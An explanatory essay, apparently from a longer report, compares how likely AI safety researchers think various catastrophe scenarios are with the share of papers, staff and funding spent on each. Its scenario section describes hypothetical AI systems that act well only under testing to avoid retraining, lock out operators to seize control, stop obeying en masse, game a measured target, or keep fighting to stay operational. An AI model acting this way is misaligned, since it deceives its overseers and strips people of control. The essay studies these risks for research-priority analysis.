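# How AI safety researchers' estimates of catastrophe scenarios compare with the research they do

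## The scenarios, and what counts as research effort

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers disagree about how such a catastrophe would come about. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reported that the median researcher surveyed in 2020 put half of the probability on three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems, those with goals people did not intend, end up in control. The other half went to war, misuse and everything else. Yet only about 2% of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences concern multi-agent safety, the study of how interactions among several AI systems, or among several parties who use them, can cause harm.

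The probability researchers assign to a scenario and the share of publications about it measure different things, so there is no reason to expect the percentages to match exactly. How far apart they are, and why, depends on how we define a scenario and research effort.

### The scenarios

In this literature, a scenario is a description of how AI could lead to a catastrophe. Researchers also call it a "threat model", a term from computer security. The scenarios fall into five families. Each is best explained with a story, though none of the stories is a forecast.

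In a misaligned takeover, one or more AI systems with goals people did not intend seize control from humans. Suppose a company trains a system to run its laboratories. The system behaves well in every test because it has worked out that its developers retrain systems that misbehave. Once copies of it run in data centres around the world, it locks its operators out and takes control of enough money, machinery and weapons that nobody can stop it. Clarke and colleagues labelled this kind of scenario "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. They later decided the label was a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and this is only the one most people remember.

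A takeover can also involve many AI systems, none of which dominates the rest. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described one in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that training can produce "greedy" patterns that expand their own influence, much as competition does in an economy or an ecosystem. For example, thousands of systems might run ports, power grids and payment networks, each still seeking influence because that helped it score well in training. This might do little harm for years. Then a financial panic could give many of them an opportunity to stop obeying at the same time, and people would be unable to correct the systems or do without them.

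In a gradual loss of control, humans lose influence step by step as AI systems take over decisions, without a seizure of power. The first part of Christiano's essay describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" of this sort, which arises because machine learning can deliver whatever people can measure. For example, a city might hand police work to a system that is rewarded for lowering the number of reported crimes. Reports then fall, partly because the system has made reporting harder. Ministries and companies use similar systems to meet their own targets, and by the time the public objects, every office that could respond depends on the systems to function. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes accumulative risk, in which many smaller, connected disruptions erode economic and political structures until society crosses a critical threshold. This damage could build up even if no AI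 system pursued a goal of its own, so accumulative risk is somewhat broader than loss of control.

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, except in a war that AI brought about. In the usual example, a small group wants to kill as many people as possible and uses an AI system to design, produce and release a pathogen. The group would have failed without the system because it lacked the expertise.

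Multipolar conflict is catastrophe from war or destructive competition among several states, groups or AI systems. In the version Clarke and colleagues gave their respondents, humans fight a war that would not have become a catastrophe without developments in AI, and the immediate cause of the catastrophe is people's deliberate use of nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons. For instance, a state might strike while it still has a deterrent if it learns that a rival's AI will soon be able to locate all its missile submarines. Competition can also cause a catastrophe without war. The research group AI Impacts notes that competition selects for any behaviour that survives well, which can produce outcomes nobody wants, and that AI may intensify this competition. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions could lose out to firms that do not, until an automated economy uses up the farmland and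 water that people need.

In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power. Coups ordinarily fail if enough soldiers and officials refuse to go along. A president who has replaced those people with personally loyal AI systems does not face that obstacle. The AI in this scenario does exactly what its user wants, so research on making systems follow their users' intentions would not prevent the takeover and might help the plotter. Clarke and colleagues had no separate entry for this kind of scenario, so a respondent who worried about it would presumably have put it under misuse or the catch-all "other scenarios".

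The families of scenarios overlap. For example, two states might go to war with autonomous weapons, and the systems on both sides might have learned in training to keep themselves in operation. If the governments agreed on a ceasefire and the weapons kept fighting, two careful researchers could classify the case differently, one as war because people started it and the other as takeover because misaligned systems continued it. Clarke and colleagues removed some overlaps by excluding misuse in a war that AI had brought about from their misuse scenario, and any case in which a takeover also occurred from their gradual scenario. They added no similar exclusion to separate war from takeover.

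A deeper dispute is whether gradual loss of control is a separate scenario from misaligned takeover. People have often corrected badly chosen targets once the harm became clear, as they did with pollution. The loss of control would be permanent only if something stopped people from correcting it, and the most likely obstacle may be AI systems that act to keep their influence. On that argument, gradual loss of control is a slow form of misaligned takeover and does not need its own heading. Someone who thinks economic dependence alone could make the loss permanent will treat the two as separate scenarios.

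### Conditional probability

Clarke and colleagues did not ask how likely each scenario was. They asked how likely it was to be the cause, given that an AI catastrophe had happened. That is a conditional probability, and the chance that a scenario happens at all is the product of two numbers:

P(scenario) = P(AI catastrophe) × P(scenario | AI catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "given". Two researchers could give the same answer to the survey question, a conditional probability of 20% for misuse, and still differ fiftyfold on how likely a catastrophe from misuse is. If one thinks the chance of any AI catastrophe is 50%, the chance of one from misuse is 10%. If the other thinks it is 1%, the chance of one from misuse is 0.2%.

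The total probability of catastrophe, however, doesn't affect how scenarios compare with each other. A researcher who thinks takeover is twice as likely as misuse given a catastrophe also thinks it is twice as likely outright. Conditional probabilities are therefore a reasonable starting point for dividing research among scenarios, but not for deciding how much to spend on AI safety in total.

The conditional probabilities also have to add up to 100%, so a change in one moves the others. Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 10%, with 5 points for takeover, 3 for misuse and 2 for war, and a technical breakthrough then halves the risk of takeover. The total falls to 7.5%. The conditional probability of war rises from 20% to about 27%, although war is no more likely than before.

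The version of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, defined an AI catastrophe as any existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented the war. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases, but that it was unclear whether respondents had understood the question that way.

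### Papers, staff and money

Research effort is work done, and nobody records it directly. Analysts use papers, staff or money as stand-ins.

Papers are public, and an analyst can sort them by topic from their titles and abstracts. But a count of conference papers leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety work appears, as well as research that companies don't publish. It also counts a two-month project the same as a two-year one. The choice of venue affects which topics are counted, since even a good study of how two governments might avoid an AI arms race would rarely go to a machine-learning conference.

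Full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) measure working time, so two people working half time count as one FTE. Compilers of staff lists usually start from organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. They therefore miss university researchers who spend most of the week on the subject under another label, and probably many groups in China. They can also overcount at broad institutes, where only some of the staff work on catastrophic risks. Compilers who give each organisation a single category would count all forty safety researchers at a laboratory as working on one topic, even if they work on several.

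Funding is an imperfect measure of research effort. It reflects what funders want, often before anyone has done the work, and the totals are hard to establish. In Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a charitable funding platform's digest of funders, some sums appear twice, once when a large funder gives to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes the money on. Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture much. Grant databases can also be incomplete. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and by far the largest funder in the field, announced a $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026, but its database does not list it. Grant totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

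All three measures miss indirect effort. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, separates direct effort, by people who set out to solve a problem, from indirect effort, by people who help to solve it while doing something else. In its example, few institutes study the causes of ageing directly, and most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research at large. Misuse and war seem similar, because people who speed up vaccine production or negotiate arms control lower the chance of those catastrophes but appear in no count of AI safety research. Misaligned takeover seems to have fewer indirect helpers, though companies do have commercial reasons to want systems that obey.

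Research in one field can also bear on more than one scenario. When a reader tried to derive priorities among research fields from the 2020 survey, Sam Clarke objected that fields and scenarios do not correspond one to one, because certain kinds of improved cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Even a perfect count of effort would not settle where more of it should go. Effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources, has a standard method for that question. Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it in quantitative form in late 2014. EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives his version as three ratios:

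- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplied together, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person or dollar.

As an invented example, suppose that completely solving misaligned takeover would cut the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and completely solving misuse would cut it by 1 point. A thousand people work on takeover and a hundred on misuse, and doubling either workforce would solve a tenth of its problem. One more person on takeover adds 0.1% to that workforce, solves about 0.01% of the problem, and cuts the risk by 0.0003 points. One more person on misuse adds 1%, solves about 0.1%, and cuts the risk by 0.001 points. An additional person therefore reduces risk more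 than three times as much by working on misuse, even though solving misuse completely would remove only a third as much risk as solving takeover.

That result assumes the scenarios are equally tractable. 80,000 Hours considers tractability, which it calls solvability, typically the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting what work will achieve. The result also depends on how the scenarios are divided. Carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, so an analyst could change the ranking by splitting takeover into parts. Finally, low effort is a reason to work on a scenario only if others have stayed away for bad reasons.

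In looser use, tractability is simply how much progress on a problem an added unit of work buys, which folds neglectedness into it. Leverage is then how much that progress changes the chance of catastrophe. The two can come apart: researchers might learn quickly how to detect deception in AI systems and still prevent little, if no company acts on the warnings. (In a later variant of the framework, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder use "leverage" for something else, the effect of existing work on the value of additional work.)

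All of this concerns the value of the next unit of effort, which can differ a good deal from the average. *Thinking at the margin*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, gives an example in which 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value in some area, and one more person would produce 5. That person should base the decision to join on the 5 rather than the average of 10. Returns usually diminish because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks they most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the previous doubling.

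The area that deserves the most effort overall may therefore be a poor choice for the next person to join the field. A researcher can believe that takeover should get the largest share of the field's effort and that the next ten recruits should study war. The second belief is a marginal preference, so it does not contradict the first.

### Four candidate explanations

A gap between what researchers fear and what they study could have four explanations, and more than one may apply. Some scenarios may be more tractable than others, so researchers work where they can make progress. Work on some scenarios may have more leverage, so the same amount of progress removes more of the risk. The allocation of research may be path-dependent, with early choices persisting after the reasons for them have weakened. Or researchers may be inconsistent and do work that does not follow from their own estimates.

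## How likely safety researchers think each scenario is

Testing any of these explanations requires knowing what researchers fear, and most of the evidence comes from one survey. Clarke and colleagues ran it online in August 2020 and published a summary in June 2021. They invited 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) replied. The people they invited included independent researchers and staff at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early theoretical work on misaligned AI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. "Safety researchers" here therefore includes people who study governance as well as people who study AI systems. The survey team named twelve of the organisations, none of them an AI company, but the list may be incomplete.

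### The 2020 survey

Respondents gave a conditional probability for each of five scenarios. In brief, these were:

- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like": several influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
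- Part 1 of "What failure looks like": AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future.
- War: a war between humans becomes an existential catastrophe because of developments in AI.
- Misuse: people intentionally misuse AI, outside such a war, and cause an existential catastrophe.

A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else. "Superintelligence" and Part 2 are misaligned takeovers. Part 1 is a mild form of gradual loss of control, because it only requires humans to lose some of their influence.

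| | Each of the five described scenarios | "Other scenarios" |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 10–12.5% | 20% |
| Mean answer | 15–18% | 25% |

On average, researchers rated no scenario as clearly the most likely. They may have had no opinion. A respondent who split the total evenly among six options would have given each 16.7%, which is close to the means for the five described scenarios.

The averages are nearly equal because researchers favoured different scenarios, and these differences roughly cancelled out. Of the respondents, 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. Giving three options 10% or less leaves at least 70% for the other three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or higher.

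The interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the answers) was 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the scenario. For "Superintelligence", the middle half ran from 5% to 20%. Answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 points, which is a lot when the means are only 15% to 25%, but still much less than if respondents were fully polarised.

When a reader asked whether respondents who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, Sam Clarke calculated the correlations and found only weak ones. Researchers who worried about war, for example, were not much more or less likely to worry about misuse. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if the team had not told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

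The respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

The high figure for "other scenarios" makes it hard to compare fears with research. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up. Respondents therefore gave a fifth to a quarter of the probability to possibilities that would be hard to find in any count of papers. "Other" is a catch-all, and twenty scenarios at 1% each would add up to a fifth, so the high figure does not mean that any particular unwritten scenario is likelier than war or takeover.

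Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may have come to expect something else to happen first, rather than lost faith in the argument for a sudden takeover. They also note that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A researcher who started in 2014 had one detailed scenario to think about, but by 2020 there were at least five. Since the shares have to add up to 100%, the original scenario would probably have lost some of its share even if it seemed as plausible as ever.

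### Why the medians fall short of 100%

The medians for the six options add up to between 70% and 82.5%, even though each respondent divided 100% among the options. Medians often don't add up to the same total as the individual answers.

In the 2020 answers, a minority of high estimates pulls the mean for each scenario above the median. A more extreme example shows how this affects the totals. Suppose three researchers each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two. Each scenario then gets one answer of 80% and two of 10%, so its median is 10% and its mean is 33.3%. The three medians add up to only 30%, while the means add up to 100%.

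The same arithmetic explains how the median respondent could put 50% on the three misalignment scenarios together when the three separate medians add up to 37.5% at most. Clarke and colleagues got the 50% by adding up each person's answers and taking the median of those totals. The means give a similar total, between 45% and 54%, so "about half" is a fairly safe summary of how much probability went to misaligned AI. The figure for any single scenario is less safe, because it could be 10% or 18% depending on the average used. The means and the median of each person's total are better guides for a comparison with shares of papers or staff, which do add up to 100%.

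Even the means may not add up to exactly 100%. The average for war may come from slightly different people than the average for misuse, because of the rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios. Based on the published ranges, the six means could total anywhere from 100% to 115%.

### How much weight the 2020 figures can bear

The scenarios overlapped, so the split between them depends partly on which label respondents chose. Clarke gave this overlap as another reason not to derive research priorities from the survey. Maxime Riche, the reader who had tried to do so, replied that the three misalignment scenarios did not seem to overlap much with war and misuse. If he is right, their 50% total is more reliable than the split among them, because confusing one misalignment scenario with another doesn't change the total.

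Riche also asked whether the survey showed that technical alignment, governance, cooperation and the prevention of misuse were within a factor of ten of each other in importance. This is a much weaker claim than a ranking, and the averages across respondents fit it if work in each field mainly affects its own scenario. But many individual respondents thought one scenario was ten times more likely than another.

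The survey's definition allowed respondents to count disasters that better use of AI would have prevented. Those who did would have had more reason to choose "war" or "other". The survey team's best guess was that most people had not thought of this reading and that it had not changed the results much, but they could not check.

A larger problem is that the full results are not public. Clarke and colleagues released an abbreviated version and offered the rest on request, so exact figures for most scenarios are missing. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a few more details from the unpublished paper. According to the post, respondents' median estimate of the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. The median rose to about 25% assuming nobody made a directed effort to prevent one.

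The blogger took the 10% to be the chance that unaligned AI would cause human extinction. That is too high, because the 10% also covers war and misuse, and an existential catastrophe might not kill everyone. A researcher who gave the median answer to both questions would put about 5% on the three misalignment scenarios together.

The post also reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical people worried more about misalignment. The blogger estimated the difference at roughly 10% against 15%, based on graphs that were hard to read. Technical researchers write the papers at machine-learning conferences, so if they give misalignment more than the average share, some of the gap between fears and papers disappears. A large gap would remain, because the two groups differed by only a few points.

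The survey's most obvious limitation is its age, since respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released. In addition, 60 of the 135 people invited did not respond. Clarke and colleagues thought their main findings were sound, but said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

### Later evidence from safety researchers

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, most of them at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley or the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four replied. He first asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. He then asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing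 what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Bensinger asked for outright probabilities and gave no list of scenarios, so his figures cannot show how researchers divided the risk. The closest thing to a total for misaligned AI is the 30% for AI systems that do not do what people intended. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 2020 survey, in which the median respondent put about 10% on AI catastrophes of every kind. Bensinger's sample was taken nine months later and came from several of the same organisations.

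Researchers might have become more worried in between, but the wording seems a more likely cause. A future could be excellent and still be drastically less valuable than the best one possible, and some respondents said they were unsure whether to count such a future. One who answered 50% to the question about AI systems thought a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. The presence of MIRI, whose staff tend to be pessimistic, probably explains little, since its researchers made up 15% of the people Bensinger contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

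The answers were at least as scattered as in 2020. On the question about AI systems, one respondent gave 2% and another 96%. In 2017, Bensinger had expected at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations to see more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical problems would drastically reduce the value of the future. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did. Bensinger was at the centre of the field and still overestimated the figure, so impressions of what safety researchers think deserve some suspicion.

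*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. The most common scenario was takeover by misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two rejected. The interviewer counted only people who raised a view themselves, so the other eight did not necessarily disagree.

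Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, was one of the two who rejected it. He argued that the story was based on the assumption that AI systems would misinterpret what people asked of them, whereas language models usually understand what a user wants from a few words. He thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a person asked for one. On that view, the main danger is misuse or an AI-enabled human takeover.

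A minority worried about more structural problems, such as instability, extreme inequality or failing institutions. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, put about 1% on an AI takeover and about 5% on wealth and power becoming so concentrated that the inequality could never be undone. She reasoned that people's labour currently limits how poor they can become, and that AI which outperforms them at everything might remove that limit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, described a scenario in which banks, courts and other institutions come to rely on AI systems that can't be trusted to follow social and legal rules. People would then lose trust in those institutions and withdraw from them, and the economy might never recover. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that barely needed humans, who would end up confined to something like a wildlife reserve the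 size of Australia.

Filan's story is a gradual loss of control, but Belrose's and Hadfield's stories don't clearly fit any of the five scenarios in the 2020 survey. Those two stories may be examples of what respondents meant by "other". Four interviewees doubted that any simple story would capture what happened. Richard Ngo, for example, expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur. A researcher with that view could fill in a survey of scenarios but would have little reason to trust their own answer.

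The interviewer did not ask for a probability for each scenario, and 17 people are too few to estimate what share of safety researchers favors each one. The interviewer also chose them partly for seniority and variety of opinion, not at random, and did not manage to interview anyone from MIRI. MIRI is closely associated with the takeover scenario, so its absence probably made that scenario look less popular than it was.

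No known survey from 2025 or 2026 asked safety researchers to divide the probability of catastrophe among scenarios, although one at a February 2026 summit asked which kinds of work should grow. The 2020 figures are the latest that are publicly known. Later evidence supports the finding that researchers disagree widely, and the interviews suggest that takeover was still the leading single scenario in 2023, but this evidence is not enough to confirm or update the 50% figure.

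### Wider panels of AI experts

Two more recent studies asked "AI experts" about catastrophic risk, but neither is an update of the earlier estimates from safety researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, most of them from academic researchers in machine learning. Only 9% of the respondents were safety researchers. The averages Field reports for that group are all consistent with whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated his statements.

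Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a scale from 1 to 5. None compared how likely different scenarios are. Field found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a tool people can control and switch off, and the other that it is an agent that may develop drives of its own. The handful of safety researchers disagreed strongly that the risks were overstated, averaging 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27. The gap was much smaller on whether advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, where safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35.

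If those small numbers can be trusted at all, safety researchers are not alone in expecting AI to want to survive, so that expectation does not by itself explain why they worry more. Safety researchers and academics differed more on whether people could always turn off a misbehaving system, averaging 1.29 and 2.93 respectively. Field wrote that data were lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

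The other study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is far larger. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers from banks and other large companies, government policymakers and university professors, as well as experts from the British and Korean AI safety institutes. It was therefore not a panel of safety researchers in the sense used so far.

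The experts considered 24 risks, from privacy violations to weapons. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause by 2030. They rated each risk separately, according to the question wording given by MIT FutureTech, which hosts the results, so the chances of catastrophe don't have to add up to 100% across the risks. For 18 of the 24, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards, and those alone add up to at least 180%.

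The risks that come closest to the scenarios in this field received these average estimates:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

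Shares calculated from the first column would not be comparable with the 2020 figures. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so it does not fit under any one scenario. "Power centralisation" includes ordinary economic inequality as well as a seizure of power. The threshold for a catastrophe was also much lower. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would qualify, so a sufficiently costly computer virus would count, whereas the 2020 respondents were thinking about the permanent loss of humanity's future.

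Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own specialism. The number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. The confidence intervals are wide (15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation), so none of the risks in the table is clearly more likely than the rest.

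In the second column, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell the most in proportion, by more than half, and the estimate for power centralisation fell the least. These differences don't reliably show which risks are easiest to reduce, because the experts were not told what the safeguards would be and may have imagined quite different policies. Saeri and colleagues also warn that large estimates have more room to fall, and that their study design cannot separate this effect from a belief that a risk is tractable.

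All the experts were asked to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks were included by 26.8%, power centralisation by 23.5%, and disinformation and influence by 22.1%. These shares are above the 12.5% that each risk would have received if the choices had been spread evenly, but no risk came near a majority. The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophic outcomes, and they disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no track record on which to base an estimate. Five years later, a much broader group still did not agree on which danger was greatest, even after two rounds of feedback.

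### AI researchers in general

Many safety researchers chose their field because they already believed that AI could be catastrophic. Most people who work on AI have other concerns. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed in the summer of 2024 to nearly 100,000 people who had written AI preprints. Of the 3,718 people who answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% named existential risk, a category that included rogue AI and human extinction.

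Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and job loss at 7.1%. Geopolitical conflict, the nearest match to the war scenario, received 0.2%.

The 3.4% for existential risk partly reflects how the researchers sorted the answers. They read each answer by hand and assigned it to up to three of about fifty categories. Worries about aligning and controlling AI had their own category, at 4.0%. Advanced AI had 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Adding all of these to existential risk gives at most 12%, and probably less, since some answers will appear in more than one category. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also cautioned in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure was incomplete. Even 12% would be a small minority, though slightly larger than the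 share that named malicious use.

A person's greatest worry also doesn't show how likely they think each scenario is. Someone could think that AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation and still name unemployment, because it seems more certain and closer. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5%, the same as in this example, and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

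O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for a probability treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. That is a fair criticism of the 5%, and it applies equally to the surveys of safety researchers. But an open question about a single worry leaves out the others a person considers serious. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that safety researchers differ from other AI researchers more in what they focus on than in the odds they give. The median safety researcher in 2020 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, only twice the median that AI researchers in general gave three years later to a somewhat narrower question.

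## What papers, staff lists and grants show about effort

The available counts of research effort group work by topic or method, so estimating what share of effort goes to each scenario requires judgement. The counts also conflict in places, mostly because they leave out different people.

### Conference papers

The most complete count of papers is a 2026 tracker covering all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 up to ICML 2026. A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, then assigned each of these to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper.

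The share of accepted papers on safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on 999 papers from two conferences because NeurIPS had not yet taken place.

| Subdomain | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model works internally) | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 | 19.6% |
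| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs built to cause errors) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their failures) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards (filters and other barriers around a model) | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
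| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents) | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do if it is misaligned) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

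The four largest subdomains contain 73% of the papers, and the eleven smallest together contain 11%.

These totals cover eight years, during which the mix of research changed. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and work on scheming barely existed at the start. But the table mostly describes recent work, because three quarters of the papers are from 2025 and 2026. The small subdomains are a small share of this recent work too. Even if all 45 papers on multi-agent safety had appeared in 2025 and 2026, they would make up only 2.6% of the 1,743 safety papers from those years, and all 26 on policy and governance would make up 1.5%.

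Each paper has only one label, which matters more for small subdomains than for large ones. A paper on whether a model knows how to culture a virus could go under biorisk or dangerous-capability evaluations, and one on detecting deception inside a model could go under scheming or interpretability. The count of three biorisk papers in eight years may therefore leave out other papers related to biological weapons.

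The boundary between safety and other research is even less certain. The tracker's makers found that safety overlaps with classes such as explainability and fairness, and they published the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that others could check it. The overlap probably affects the two largest subdomains most, because interpretability is close to explainability, which has its own class outside safety, and alignment training is close to the ordinary work of making a chatbot useful.

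*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on a table of 323 events, shows how far the second of these boundaries has moved. It counts preprints (papers posted online, often before formal publication) on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods, which train a model on people's preferences among its answers. There were 25 in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers helped develop these methods, and companies now use them to fine-tune commercial language models generally, so an analyst could reasonably count a new paper on them as safety research or as product development.

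Stricter rules for counting papers would change the comparison only a little, even though they would change the largest numbers a lot. If half of the papers on interpretability and alignment training were excluded, the total would fall to 1,771, and the share for multi-agent safety would rise from 1.9% to 2.5%.

The tracker's makers did not score how relevant each paper is to existential risk. They found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed about it. A paper on stopping a model from using rude words can therefore count as much as one on stopping it from sabotaging its operators.

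Most of these papers also come from outside the organisations that dominate the surveys of safety researchers. The makers searched for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a connection for about 600 of some 2,300 papers. For 2026 it was 150 of 954, or 16%. These are minimums, since the makers searched only each paper's first page and acknowledgments, and think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Even so, any difference between what safety researchers said in the 2020 survey and what the conferences publish is partly due to the two coming from different groups of people. A professor who works on adversarial robustness, for example, may never have thought about takeover scenarios and wasn't surveyed about them.

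### Preprints

The conferences publish only a minority of the work. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted safety preprints with one combined keyword search, which avoided counting any twice, and found 351 from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. The conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, about a fifth of that year's preprint count.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that a forum user called Corm built from citations rather than keywords. Corm began with about 350 known papers, gathered around 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read the roughly 3,000 that were most clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers for the whole period since 2020. The keyword search found slightly more than that for 2025 alone, so estimates of the field's size depend heavily on how the papers are counted.

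Both methods are biased towards established topics. A keyword search finds papers that use the expected words, and a citation search finds papers that cite the ones already in the list. A paper on AI and nuclear stability in an international relations journal might do neither, so both searches would miss it.

Corm, a former quantitative trader who was new to the field, thought that most of the papers lacked substance and that academics had written them mainly to advance their careers. If this impression is even partly right, counts of papers will overstate the effort on topics where it is easy to produce something new. Corm's example was interpretability, since language models are so complicated that there is always another part to examine.

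### Staff

According to a count from September 2025, the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy research, governance and advocacy. For 2022, the same compiler had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. For the new count, the compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. For organisations with wider interests, the compiler guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

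The technical list gives each organisation one category. Adding up the rows for organisations that were still active produces these totals:

| Category | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 210 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
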